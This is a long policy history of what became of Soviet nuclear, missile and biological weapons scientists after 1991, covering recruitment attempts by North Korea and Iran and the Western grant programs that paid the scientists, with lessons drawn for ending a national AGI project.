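# What happens to weapons scientists when state programs end, and what it suggests for a national AGI project

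## What is feared when a state ends a weapons program or a large research project?

A state that ends a weapons program or a very large research project can put thousands of people with rare skills out of work at once. They may fight the decision, and if they lose, they may take their knowledge elsewhere. The best-known case is the Soviet Union, which developed its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in a closed network of state laboratories, factories and cities. When it dissolved in December 1991, its successor states, especially Russia, could no longer properly pay the people who worked there, and Western governments began to worry that others would hire them.

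Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, told the US Senate in January 1992 that nearly one million former Soviet citizens had helped produce nuclear weapons, and that one or two thousand of them could design one. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup* (Kosminsky 1992), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, cited those figures and described the cuts ahead. Russia was about to halve its weapons purchases, and American intelligence officials expected its spending on military research and development to fall by about 30 percent. The KGB's controls on where weapons scientists could travel had also weakened.

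On 14 February 1992 the US secretary of state, James Baker, visited a former Soviet nuclear weapons laboratory in the Urals that had never before admitted an American. Its best-paid scientists earned about 1,500 roubles a month, less than $15 at the tourist exchange rate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Soviet Nuclear Lab Seeks U.S. Aid*. Baker told about a hundred of them that "outlaw regimes and terrorists may try to exploit your situation", and said that the United States and Germany wanted to sponsor peaceful work for them inside Russia. That proposal led to the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which the United States, Japan, Russia and the European Community agreed to set up later that year, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996).

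Baker's hosts disagreed. The deputy director, Vladislav Nikitin, said nobody had left the institute and he knew of no job offers from abroad. He thought talk of a brain drain was partly to blame for giving his scientists the idea. The scientific director, Yevgeny Avrorin, predicted that all of them would stay if the laboratory remained open and found money for challenging projects. Both men had reasons to say so, since Nikitin was vouching for his staff and Avrorin was asking for funds.

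The National Academies' *Introduction and Background*, the opening chapter of the same assessment, reports that by the mid-1990s many Russian institutes were still living on 25 to 50 percent of their 1980 budgets and often missed their payrolls for months. In October 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of the laboratory that Baker had toured, killed himself, partly out of shame. *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge* (Weiner, 2011) reports that his staff had gone five months without pay, and that their pay, when it came, averaged about $30 a month.

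### Resistance and dispersal

Kosminsky put two different fears into a single sentence: that Soviet nuclear scientists would sell their services to states like Libya, and that "a vast out-of-work army of influential technocrats" would try to overthrow Russia's new democracy. Writers of the time often combined these fears, perhaps because both concern the same people, but they call for different remedies.

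Resistance is what the staff of a program do to keep it alive. It usually begins before the program ends, while they can still influence the decision. Kosminsky's technocrats, turning on the government after it had let them go, are a late and extreme example. More commonly, directors, engineers and the towns that depend on them lobby ministers and legislators, warn of the dangers of closure, and propose new missions for the old organization. Political scientists call such a group a constituency, meaning people whose jobs, budgets or standing depend on a program and who can press for its survival. They oppose restraint, which is a decision to stop, pause or limit the program, whether a government makes it alone or by treaty. In a 1994 passage that the National Academies quote, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development predicted that resistance to change in post-Soviet science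 would come chiefly from old corporate loyalties, now directed at "maintaining acquired advantages".

Not every protest by weapons workers is resistance in this sense. Thousands of workers in the Russian nuclear complex went on strike in the 1990s, and some scientists travelled to Moscow to protest, but the demands Weiner mentions were for back wages and higher pay. Workers with those demands may not care much whether they are paid to build warheads or to do other work.

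Dispersal comes afterwards, when staff carry their knowledge to other employers. Most of it is harmless. A bomb physicist who joins a bank, for example, takes no secrets that the bank can use. The harmful part is proliferation, the spread of dangerous weapons or capabilities, or of the knowledge to make them, to states or groups that lacked them. Weapons brain drain is proliferation through the movement of weapons experts, or their knowledge, to foreign programs. Experts can pass on their knowledge without emigrating, so counts of emigrants miss some of these transfers. A specialist can teach foreign students at home. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars of the region, pointed out that a specialist can also keep a flat in Russia and travel abroad to sell what he knows.

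Resistance and dispersal also leave different kinds of evidence. Resistance needs many people and works largely in the open, through testimony, petitions and friendly legislators, so historians can find it. Dispersal can do serious harm with only a handful of people, who have every reason to hide it. If historians find no campaign to save a program, there probably was no strong one, but finding no sale of weapons knowledge is much weaker evidence that none took place. The average loyalty of a laboratory's scientists is also a poor measure of the risk of dispersal, because even if 99 in 100 stay loyal, the hundredth may still cause a serious problem.

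### Why a remedy for one fear can feed the other

Weapons scientists who keep their salaries and laboratories have little reason to sell their knowledge abroad. But they also remain part of an organization whose directors want more of the work it knows how to do, and they can help it resist the program's end. Suddenly dismissing them breaks up that opposition, perhaps permanently, but it also puts them all on the job market at once, which raises the risk that some will sell what they know.

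Redirection is an attempt to escape this trade-off by paying weapons experts to do civilian work, or placing them in civilian jobs, so that they do not sell their skills. In the strict sense, the experts leave weapons work for good, and the program's constituency shrinks. In practice, the American programs for former Soviet scientists drifted toward "engagement", which was easier. The Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* distinguishes redirection, which creates jobs outside the weapons complex, from engagement, which provides short-term research income to people who might well stay inside it. Engagement tended to reach younger experts who posed little risk of proliferation and expected to remain in the complex, and they did not leave weapons work. Skeptics in Washington concluded that American money was freeing Russian money to rebuild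 the Russian military.

Avrorin's own plan shows how hard it is to separate civilian work from preserving weapons expertise. He wanted his laboratory to make industrial diamonds with controlled explosions, and he expected a profit within the year. This civilian work would have paid the staff, but it would also have kept a team of explosives and weapons specialists together, in the same buildings and under the same management, presumably able to go back to bombs if a later government asked. Whether the plan counts as a success depends on whether one fears weapons scientists going unpaid or the state keeping its ability to build bombs.

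American weapons scientists who knew their Russian colleagues well leaned toward keeping such teams together. *Nuclear Experts*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reports that they came to think keeping Russia's nuclear institutes and closed cities stable was more important than preventing a brain drain, because the safety of the weapons and materials depended on that stability. This argument is strong when a state means to keep its arsenal, as Russia did, but much weaker when the aim is to end a program for good, because a stable institute is what a revival would need.

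Fear of dispersal is also useful to people resisting a program's end. Viktor Mikhailov, a Russian deputy minister for nuclear power, warned in early 1992 of "hundreds of big and small Chernobyls." Kosminsky considered this deliberate hype, and wrote that Mikhailov wanted his ministry to have sole control of the $400 million that Congress had voted for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. A director who says "fund us or our people will go to Iran" may be right, but he is also making a strong case for his own budget, so outsiders have trouble telling how much to believe.

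### From unemployed expert to proliferation risk

The programs of the 1990s rested on what Weiner describes as an assumption that a financially desperate weapons scientist is a proliferation risk. Desperation alone does not get anyone a bomb, though. Four things have to hold together:

1. The expert knows something useful to a weapons program.
2. The expert is willing to sell it, or to work for someone who wants it.
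3. A buyer exists and can reach the expert.
4. The buyer can use what it gets.

If any one of them fails, the loss of the job is a misfortune for the expert and no danger to anybody else.

Far fewer people had *useful knowledge* than worked in the programs. Gates's million included everyone involved in production, but he put the number of designers at only one or two thousand. Kosminsky also cites another estimate from the time, that three to five thousand people had experience in producing plutonium or enriching uranium. The ISTC used larger figures because it also counted chemical and biological weapons. According to the National Research Council's *Emigration of Scientists and Engineers* (1996), these were 10,000 to 20,000 core specialists in Russia and another 40,000 to 50,000 people whose experience might interest a hostile state. These counts don't measure how much one person can carry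 away, since part of any weapons program is tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and can't be fully written down.

*Willingness* depends partly on money, but also heavily on a person's outside option, the best job he or she could take if the present one ended. In *Proliferation and the Former Soviet Union*, a study for the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment (1994) worried most about nuclear and missile specialists, because their work had few civilian counterparts. Chemists and biologists had skills with more obvious civilian uses. Avrorin rejected the idea of paying his scientists to do nothing, arguing that a specialist needs interesting work as well as a living. Weiner notes that later polls found many Russian weapons experts willing to work on military programs in countries such as North Korea, Syria, Iran and Iraq. The polls may overstate how many would actually go,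 since saying yes to a pollster is much easier than moving one's family to Pyongyang.

A *buyer* has to want the expertise, have money, and make contact. In 1992 nobody in the West doubted that some governments wanted it, but it was less certain that they could make contact with the scientists. The Urals laboratory, two hours' drive from the nearest large city, had forbidden its employees to travel abroad until 1987, and families had worked there for generations. Such isolation protects secrets even when pay collapses, at least until borders open and recruiters learn where to look.

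People can easily overlook whether a buyer is able to use the knowledge. A government that hires a warhead designer but has no plutonium or highly enriched uranium cannot build a warhead. It needs plants, machine tools, other trained people and years of funding, and the designer can supply at most some of these. The requirements are lighter for some weapons than for others, and they change as a country's own industry improves.

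A made-up calculation shows how the conditions combine. Take 2,000 weapons designers. Suppose that one in ten would sell his knowledge, that one in ten of those meets a buyer, and that half of the buyers can put it to use. Then

$$2{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 10.$$

Ten bomb designers would be an alarming number, even though they are a tiny share of 2,000. Halving any one of the fractions halves the result, so a government can work on whichever it can most easily reduce. Salaries and redirection can reduce the fraction who are willing. Travel controls and intelligence work, such as the lists of Soviet atomic scientists that the CIA was drawing up in 1992, can reduce contact with buyers, and export controls on materials and equipment can limit a buyer's ability to use what an expert brings. The real fractions depend on one another, since a rich buyer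 makes more people willing, and nobody knew them in 1992.

### Why the question comes up for AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and some people in Washington want the government to build it. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). A national AGI project is a government-led program of this sort. It might nationalize the existing companies, work in partnership with them, or start afresh (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025). A government that had built one might later want to stop it, and would then have to decide what to do about its staff.

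Both fears already appear in the literature on restricting AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, including the political influence of AI companies and the relocation of researchers to countries that are hard to monitor. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites the ISTC as a precedent for tracking AI researchers' employment and acknowledges that the treaty might put technical experts out of work. It estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which is fewer than the number of core weapons specialists in Russia.

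### The cases

No past program closely matches a national AGI project, and no single case tests both fears well. The table lists the most informative cases.

| Program | Year of ending | People, roughly | Fear it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet weapons complex | 1991 | 10,000–20,000 core specialists in Russia; 40,000–50,000 more with useful experience | Dispersal |
| South African nuclear weapons | 1989–1991 | About 1,000 over the program's life | Dispersal |
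| Cold War defense industries, East and West | Cuts from about 1990 | Millions | Both, through the outside options of the workers |
| Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas | 1993 | About 2,000 at the laboratory | Dispersal, with no weapon at stake |
| American nuclear weapons laboratories | Never closed; limits on testing from 1963 | About 20,000 in the early 1990s | Resistance |
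| Apollo, the American Moon program | 1972 | About 400,000 at its peak | Resistance |

The headcounts give only a rough sense of scale because they cover different groups. Apollo's includes factory workers at hundreds of contractors, while the Soviet figures mostly count specialists whom a foreign weapons program might want to hire.

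## Did Soviet weapons scientists sell their knowledge after 1991?

A few Soviet weapons scientists sold their knowledge after 1991, and others tried. The better-documented cases involve fewer than a hundred people, from a weapons complex that had employed hundreds of thousands. Russian police stopped most of them at an airport. Some sales probably remain undiscovered, but there is no sign of the mass exodus that Western governments feared in 1992.

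### The complex and its collapse

The Soviet Union built ten closed cities for nuclear weapons work, most of them in the 1940s and 1950s. They did not appear on maps, and residents needed official permission to leave. *Proliferation Concerns in the Russian Closed Nuclear Weapons Complex Cities* (Flores, 2004) puts their weapons workforce at about 120,000. Its population figures for the ten cities, mostly from around 2000, total roughly 750,000. Missile enterprises stood in or near open cities and worked under fewer restrictions.

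The biological weapons program was also very large. Kenneth Alibek, a former senior manager of the program, estimated that it had about 70,000 staff, according to Jonathan Tucker's 1999 article *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Scientists with doctorates were a minority, but technicians also gained sensitive knowledge. Shalkovskyi's *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon* (2002) gives figures of 60,000 for biological weapons and about 30,000 for chemical weapons.

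The Soviet state had given its weapons scientists higher pay, usually free housing, and shops with far better food than the surrounding regions had, according to Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal's introduction to Tikhonov's *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (2001), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. These privileges had drawn top graduates to remote places, but they almost entirely disappeared in the 1990s.

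Russia's state institutes employed close to a million scientists and engineers in 1991 and between 650,000 and 750,000 by 1994, according to estimates cited by the National Research Council. The nuclear laboratories lost fewer people than most. Arzamas-16, the oldest of them, went from about 25,000 staff in the 1980s to 20,000 in the mid-1990s. The biological centers fared worse. One of the largest, at Obolensk near Moscow, lost 54 percent of its staff between 1990 and 1996, though only 28 percent of its scientists with doctorates. Issues in Science and Technology reports that some directors protected their best people by dismissing junior ones. Even so, after the rouble collapsed in August 1998, senior biologists were not being paid their salaries, which averaged only $100 a month.

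In the nuclear cities, the usual hardship was unpaid work rather than unemployment. An unpaid physicist still had a flat, colleagues and some hope that the money would return. Federal funding for the nuclear sites did stabilize in the early 2000s, according to Flores.

### What the scientists said they would do

Valentin Tikhonov, a Russian sociologist who studied migration, surveyed specialists in five of the nuclear cities (Sarov, Snezhinsk, Seversk, Zarechny and Trekhgorny) and at missile enterprises in Miass, Votkinsk and Korolev. Some of these places were still closed to Western scholars. He found that more than 62 percent of employees in the nuclear cities earned less than $50 a month. His other main results allow a rough comparison between the nuclear and missile specialists.

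| | Nuclear cities | Missile enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| Had to take a second job | 58% | 28% |
| Reported worse conditions than in 1992 | 89% | 67% |
| Wanted to work abroad or emigrate | 14% | 25% |

In the missile enterprises, 21 percent of respondents also said they would work in another country's military complex. One respondent in the nuclear cities explained, "What does it matter, the main thing is that I should be paid money." The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2001) reported the study as evidence of a looming proliferation threat.

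Few people acted on these wishes. If 14 percent of the 120,000 workers in the nuclear cities had gone abroad, about 17,000 people would have left. Yet Pikayev and Wolfsthal, introducing the same study, knew of only one attempt by a large group to leave for a country of concern, and of no concrete evidence that anyone else had gone. Many people who say they want to leave never do, and the survey answers don't show which countries they had in mind. A missile engineer willing to work for a foreign military might have been thinking of France. Later polls, including one by Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber, asked about states such as North Korea by name.

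The table also suggests that hardship alone doesn't explain why people were willing to leave. The missile specialists were better off by both measures, yet a larger share of them wanted to go. Perhaps life in open cities had given them more contact with the outside world, or perhaps the two groups answered slightly different questions. In a statistical study of 33 Russian regions, Flores similarly found that higher incomes were associated with more people moving out, and warned that raising incomes in the closed cities might therefore lead more people to leave. But Flores had migration data only for the six regions that contain the closed cities, and the departure of a few hundred specialists would hardly show in figures for a whole region.

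A survey like Tikhonov's can measure how many people might listen to a recruiter. One recruiter had found dozens of such people in Miass years before Tikhonov's study.

### The missile engineers bound for North Korea

In April 1991 North Koreans approached Anatoly Rubtsov, a Russian physicist, at a seminar in Beijing. Their embassy in Moscow paid him to recruit other scientists, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments*. From February 1992 he sought out missile specialists in Miass, where the Makeyev Design Bureau designed the missiles for Russia's submarines. Posing as a government official, he offered them $1,500 to $4,000 a month. In August ten of his recruits flew to North Korea to check that the offer was real.

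On 15 October 1992 Russian police stopped 32 engineers at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport as they prepared to fly to North Korea. Police stopped a second group on 5 November, which brought the total to 64. The first group spent two months at a rest house near Moscow and then went home to Miass. Georgy Kunadze, a Russian deputy foreign minister, threatened to suspend diplomatic relations, and in January 1993 North Korea promised not to employ Russian missile and nuclear specialists. In November 1993 Russia announced that it had expelled the North Korean diplomat, a major general, who had organized the recruitment.

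The evidence for this attempt is strong, because Russian officials, several of the recruits and Rubtsov himself all described it publicly. Accounts differ on some details, such as the date of the arrests. A Washington Post story that the South African news site IOL reprinted in 2017 places them in 1993, but reports from the time agree on the autumn of 1992.

The number of Russians who reached North Korea by other routes is less certain. Yuri Solomonov, a leading Russian missile designer, said in 2017 that some had worked on the country's weapons program in the 1990s (Shuster, *How North Korea Built a Nuclear Arsenal*, 2018). Kunadze told Shuster that the borders were open and that scientists broke no Russian law by going, so the government could only reason with them. American and South Korean intelligence officials also concluded that Makeyev scientists had eventually found work in North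 Korea as consultants. These sources were informed, and Solomonov had no obvious reason to invent a story that embarrassed his own industry, but none of them gave names or numbers.

Two missiles that North Korea tested in 2016 closely resemble a Soviet submarine missile from the Makeyev design bureau. North Korea probably obtained the bureau's designs, but it could have done so without hiring the people who drew them. In the early 1990s the bureau was also openly marketing its missiles as satellite launchers, through a joint venture with American investors. The North Korean tests came more than twenty years after the Soviet collapse, a delay that analysts attribute to the country's lack of suitable machine tools and materials. Such shortages are one reason why hiring an expert may achieve little by itself.

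According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, two of the would-be recruits said in 1994 that the first contacts had come through their employers, and that Russians then in North Korea might have left with official permission. If they were right, some of the knowledge left Russia with the help of institutions that also needed money, and paying individual scientists would not have been enough to stop that.

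Other claims about North Korea are much weaker. South Korean radio reported that Russia had stopped 36 nuclear physicists at the airport in Khabarovsk, in the Russian Far East, but the Center for Nonproliferation Studies notes that there were reportedly no scheduled flights from there to North Korea. In January 1994 a Japanese magazine reported that 160 Russians had helped North Korea's missile and nuclear programs since the mid-1980s, citing what it called a secret Russian memorandum. The chief of the Russian General Staff said that the office named as the memorandum's author did not exist, and listed other errors. He would have denied a genuine memorandum too, but errors this specific are a good reason not to rely on the figure.

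### Iran and the biologists

Iran's approach to biologists was more patient and often looked like ordinary scientific exchange. Most public information about it comes from interviews The New York Times published in December 1998, which Issues in Science and Technology summarizes. Iranian delegations visited institutes of the former biological program and proposed scientific or commercial contacts. They offered jobs paying up to $5,000 a month, more than many scientists there could earn in a year. Two Russian scientists said the visitors had asked them outright to help develop biological weapons. Most of those approached refused, including Valery Lipkin, deputy director of a Moscow institute. But scientists told the newspaper that at least five of their colleagues had gone to Iran.

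The recruitment effort is well documented, since people at several institutes described similar visits, but the evidence that anyone accepted is weaker. The figure of five comes from colleagues' secondhand accounts, and having a job in Iran doesn't prove that someone worked on weapons. An Iranian opposition group said in January 1999 that several Russians had signed contracts, some for a year, and named defense organizations where it said Russian experts were working, but the group wanted to discredit the Iranian government. Shalkovskyi reviewed the published evidence on chemical and biological specialists and concluded that the brain drain was real but very limited, with Iran and Syria each hiring some Russians. The review relied heavily on press reports, so it adds little independent confirmation.

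Even a willing seller could fail to find a buyer. Igor Domaradsky, a former director of the Obolensk center, wrote in his memoirs that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. A year later he made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a republic within Russia. He reportedly heard nothing from either.

### The dispute over Vyacheslav Danilenko

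The most contested case is that of Vyacheslav Danilenko, who worked for nearly thirty years at Chelyabinsk-70, the laboratory in the Urals. He helped pioneer the use of explosives to make tiny synthetic diamonds, the sort of business Avrorin hoped would support the laboratory. He left in 1989 or 1991, moved to Ukraine and set up a diamond company, but by the mid-1990s he was short of money. In 1995 he contacted the Iranian embassy to offer his expertise. Seyed Abbas Shahmoradi, the head of Iran's Physics Research Center, gave him a contract, and he worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002.

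This account comes from *Russian Scientist Helped Nuclear Program?*, which Albright, Brannan and colleagues wrote in 2011 for the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank. They drew on documents from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities worldwide. In November of that year, the IAEA reported "strong indications" that a foreign expert had helped Iran develop an explosive system for use in a nuclear weapon. It did not name the expert but said that, according to a member state, he had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons program. Albright and colleagues used other IAEA documents to identify him as Danilenko.

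Danilenko denied helping Iran build nuclear weapons. He told the IAEA that he had lectured and built some equipment, but conceded that he could not rule out that Iran had used his information for other purposes. He told a Russian newspaper that he was not a nuclear physicist and had not founded Iran's nuclear program, though the IAEA had not claimed either.

The journalist Gareth Porter soon disputed the whole story in *IAEA's 'Soviet Nuclear Scientist' Never Worked on Weapons*, arguing that Danilenko had worked solely on diamonds from the start of his career. He believed that the member state, almost certainly Israel, had learned where Danilenko used to work and assumed he had made weapons there, and that the IAEA had failed to check. Porter also pointed out that Iran had a real interest in nanotechnology, so the diamond work need not have been a cover.

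The institute replied with a study of Danilenko's career, Gorwitz's *Vyacheslav Danilenko*. It showed that Danilenko had belonged to a research group whose work on explosions served weapons design, and that he had published on measuring explosions as well as on diamonds. He had described his diamond research of the early 1960s but had never said what else he did at the laboratory. Gorwitz acknowledged that open sources do not show how much Danilenko shared with the Iranians.

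Gorwitz is more convincing than Porter on Danilenko's background. Porter's claim that Danilenko worked only on diamonds is hard to reconcile with his other publications, and making diamonds with explosives draws on some of the same physics as weapons work. A diamond specialist from that laboratory could have been useful to a weapons program without having designed a warhead. Porter's objection to the sourcing is stronger. The IAEA saw a marked similarity between a technique in one of Danilenko's papers and one in documents about Iran's program, but those documents came from a member state, and Iran calls such material fake. Danilenko's work in Iran for the head of this center is well established. It seems probable, though not proven, that this work helped its weapons research, and his intentions remain unknown.

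The scientist had already left his laboratory and moved to another country, so programs that paid the current staff of Russian weapons laboratories would not have reached him. He went looking for a buyer himself, after he had struggled to make a living in civilian work.

### Teaching at home

By the late 1990s some specialists thought emigration was no longer the main danger. Parrish and Robinson (2000), in *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain*, warned of "brain drain through training", in which foreign students learn weapons and missile technology at institutions in the former Soviet Union. Their main example was a course for Iranian students at the Baltic State Technical University in St Petersburg. The Russian government closed the course in July 1998, citing national security.

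There is firm evidence that this program existed, because the Russian government shut it down. It is less clear how much the students learned and what they did with that knowledge in Iran. Such a course could spread more knowledge than one engineer leaving, since a lecturer can teach a new class every year.

Specialists could also help foreign programs without moving abroad. Issues in Science and Technology describes foreign agents who approached biologists in Russia for information and designs, often under cover of legitimate business. It also raises the possibility of "moonlighting by modem", meaning paid advice by e-mail or fax, but gives no confirmed case. Such advice would be very hard to detect.

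### Where most of them went

Most people who left Soviet weapons institutes and other laboratories stayed in the country and gave up science. Directors told the National Research Council that many of their best people had taken nontechnical jobs in Russian business. Young people were especially likely to leave, and the average age of the scientific staff at several institutes rose above 50.

Emigrants made up a small share of the scientists who left Russian institutes. Between 1990 and 1993, slightly over 2,000 science-sector workers emigrated each year, including people without degrees. At that rate, about 6,000 would have emigrated between 1991 and 1994, while the number of scientists and engineers in Russian institutes fell by 250,000 to 350,000. The two figures count somewhat different groups, but they suggest that only about one in fifty of those who left emigrated. Other scientists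 went abroad temporarily. At the Ioffe Institute, a leading physics institute in St Petersburg, about 100 of 1,200 scientists were working abroad at any given time.

The weapons scientists who emigrated seem to have gone mainly to rich countries. Andrew Weber, a Pentagon official, estimated in the late 1990s that about 300 former scientists from Biopreparat, the largest organization in the biological program, had moved to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Pikayev said in 2001 that many scientists had left the closed nuclear cities and were known to have gone to the West (Dawn, *Leftover nuclear nightmares*, 2001). Many of the Soviet Jews who settled in Israel from about 1990 were also scientists and engineers, though not necessarily from weapons work. Specialists who could get a job in the United States or Israel had little reason to consider North Korea, but those with that choice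 were probably the best qualified.

All of these counts are uncertain. Russia's statistical center for science described its figures on emigrating scientists as very limited and called the origin of the sensational numbers in the press a mystery. Weber's estimate is also incomplete, because nobody knew how many of the biologists had gone to countries that might want biological weapons.

The cases that became public are also an unrepresentative sample. The engineers from Miass became known because police stopped them, and Danilenko because inspectors were investigating Iran, nine years after he had left it. A specialist who spent a few months abroad and came home quietly might never appear in any record, especially in the 1990s, when the trip may have been legal. The evidence therefore rules out thousands of departures to hostile states, since institutes and intelligence agencies would have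 noticed so many missing people, but it cannot rule out dozens. In 2018 Shuster reported that a UN panel had asked Russia for the names and passport numbers of any weapons scientists who might have passed through on their way to North Korea, but Russia did not reply.

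## How did the programs that paid former Soviet weapons scientists work?

Foreign governments supported former Soviet weapons scientists in two main ways. Research grants paid them by the day for civilian work, usually at the institutes that already employed them. Commercial programs tried to start businesses that would give them permanent jobs. Most of this support came through two international centers and two US Department of Energy programs.

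| Program | Started work | Method | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), Moscow | 1994 | Research grants | Russia withdrew; the center moved to Kazakhstan |
| Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU), Kyiv | 1995 | Research grants | The US government ordered its own withdrawal in January 2026 |
| Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention | 1994 | Joint projects with American companies | Expanded to Iraq and Libya from 2004 |
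| Nuclear Cities Initiative | 1998 | New civilian jobs in Russia's closed cities | Ended in 2006 |

### A small part of Nunn-Lugar

The scientist programs were part of a much larger American effort that dealt mainly with weapons and materials. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar proposed the effort, which became the Cooperative Threat Reduction program. In November 1991, three months after a failed coup in Moscow, Congress authorized up to $400 million for it from the Defense Department's budget. The department later spent roughly $1 billion on destroying Russian chemical weapons, most of it on a single plant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. All the ISTC's donors together gave about the same amount in 17 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* (2011).

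The ISTC was slow to start. Translating its founding agreement into all the official languages of the European Community took months, and the founders did not sign it until November 1992. By then President Boris Yeltsin was in open conflict with the Russian parliament, which refused to consider the agreement. According to *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman 1998), the center's staff went to Moscow anyway, borrowed offices from the Ministry of Atomic Energy and prepared projects while they waited. Alessi had been the first American on the center's board and Lehman was its chairman, so they knew the center's history well but also had an interest in praising it.

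The board first met in March 1994, 17 months after police stopped the Miass engineers. The center's grants therefore cannot explain why most specialists stayed at home in 1992 and 1993, although the promise of grants may have helped.

Ukraine was reluctant to join a center based in Moscow. In 1993 it agreed with the United States, Canada and Sweden to set up the STCU, which was smaller but followed nearly the same procedures.

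### One project, from proposal to payment

The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined 35 of the centers' projects at nine institutes. Its report *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) and Alessi and Lehman's account together show how a project went from idea to payment.

A team of scientists wrote a proposal with a work plan and a list of participants. Their institute sent it to their government, which had to approve it before the center could consider it. Four biological institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defense never submitted a proposal, so the donors could not reach the scientists there.

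The host government also certified participants' weapons experience, which the centers classified with numbered codes. At the ISTC, for example, 3.3 meant spreading biological agents and 2.2 meant producing chemical ones. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) explains that each participant declared a code, which the institute's director and then the responsible ministry certified. ISTC officials told GAO that they could not check these declarations independently and that the Russian government refused to supply résumés. An institute short of money had a reason to exaggerate its staff's weapons experience, and secrecy gave some people a reason to hide theirs.

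The center then sent the proposal to the governments that might pay for it. The United States reviewed about 1,000 proposals a year, and each had to pass three tests:

1. A policy review looked for conflicts with American policy, such as an institute's work with Iran in sensitive fields.
2. A scientific review asked two or three American specialists whether the work was worth doing. It also checked that former senior weapons scientists made up at least half the team, though the United States would share the cost of some projects that fell short.
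3. A proliferation review asked whether the research could help anyone build weapons. Reviewers rejected a rocket for launching several satellites at once because it could also have launched several warheads. They also considered whether a grant might keep open a weapons institute that would otherwise have shrunk.

Passing all three did not guarantee a grant. Before the ISTC board met in March 2001, American officials reviewed 148 proposals, found 92 suitable and had money for 31. They favored proposals that had strong research, included many senior weapons scientists, and came from institutes that worried them. A scientifically weak proposal could still get funded if it came from an institute of particular concern.

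Some of the chosen projects were close to weapons physics. The ISTC's annual report for 2005 features an American-funded project at Sarov, the laboratory formerly called Arzamas-16, to study how powerful electric currents make metal shells implode, or collapse inward. The Sarov scientists ran three joint experiments with Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Many nuclear weapons also work by implosion, so the project kept weapons skills in practice, as Avrorin's diamond business would have done.

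Once the board had approved a project, the center and the team signed an agreement. After checking the project's quarterly financial report, the center paid each participant's wages tax-free into a personal bank account. This prevented institutes that were behind on their payrolls from spending the wages on something else. Each institute received at most 10 percent of a project's cost for overheads such as heating and electricity. Russia contributed office space and gave up the tax it would have collected.

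### Checking the work

The center's technical specialists and accountants, most of them Russian or Ukrainian, spent at least one day at the institute during each project. They interviewed participants in private, compared timesheets with the financial reports, and looked at the experiments and equipment. American collaborators also followed the research, and Defense Department auditors carried out 84 audits in 1999 and 2000.

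Most of the problems they found were minor. The worst case that staff in Kyiv could recall was a scientist who had charged for days he spent in the hospital, and he paid the money back. Some participants claimed the hours in the project's budget rather than the hours they had worked, which were often more. At one Russian institute, auditors found that some scientists could not show they had done the work they charged for, and the State Department stopped funding new projects there until the institute resolved the problem.

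Institutes received 20 to 35 days' notice of each inspection. Inspectors could examine only the project itself and had no right to ask what a scientist did on other days. The agreements also did not stop Russian participants from continuing to work on nuclear weapons.

### What a scientist cost

Around 2000 a senior weapons scientist earned an average of $20 to $22 a day from the grants. The average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. The centers paid for at most 220 days a year, so a full-time senior scientist at $21 a day cost

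$$220 \text{ days} \times 21 \text{ dollars} = 4{,}620 \text{ dollars a year}.$$

Very few senior scientists worked full time on American-funded projects in 2000. The table shows GAO's figures for how many days they spent on these projects, with their pay calculated at $21 a day.

| Days worked in 2000 | Senior scientists | Pay for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 3,156 | Up to $1,050 |
| 51–100 | 1,773 | Up to $2,100 |
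| 101–150 | 961 | Up to $3,150 |
| 151–200 | 447 | Up to $4,200 |
| Over 200 | 207 | Up to $4,620 |

The midpoints of the bands give an average of about 70 days, which comes to a little under $1,500 a year. In 2005, the ISTC paid a similar amount, $43.9 million directly to 24,984 people, or about $1,760 each.

Equipment, travel and overheads added to the cost. In the late 1990s the average ISTC project cost about $320,000 and lasted 30 months. The center had by then funded 593 projects involving 21,000 people, or about 35 people per project. On those figures, the full yearly cost per participant was

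$$\frac{320{,}000}{2.5 \times 35} \approx 3{,}660 \text{ dollars}.$$

If many people took part in more than one project, the teams were larger than 35 and the cost per participant was lower.

At these rates the donors could have afforded to pay far more people. The centers' officials estimated that the Soviet Union had between 30,000 and 75,000 senior weapons scientists. Paying all of them full time would have cost between $139 million and $347 million a year in wages, less than Congress authorized for Nunn-Lugar in 1991. The donors would still have needed useful research for them to do, and permission from their governments. The average participant was paid only part time and had about 150 working days left each year for other work, including weapons work.

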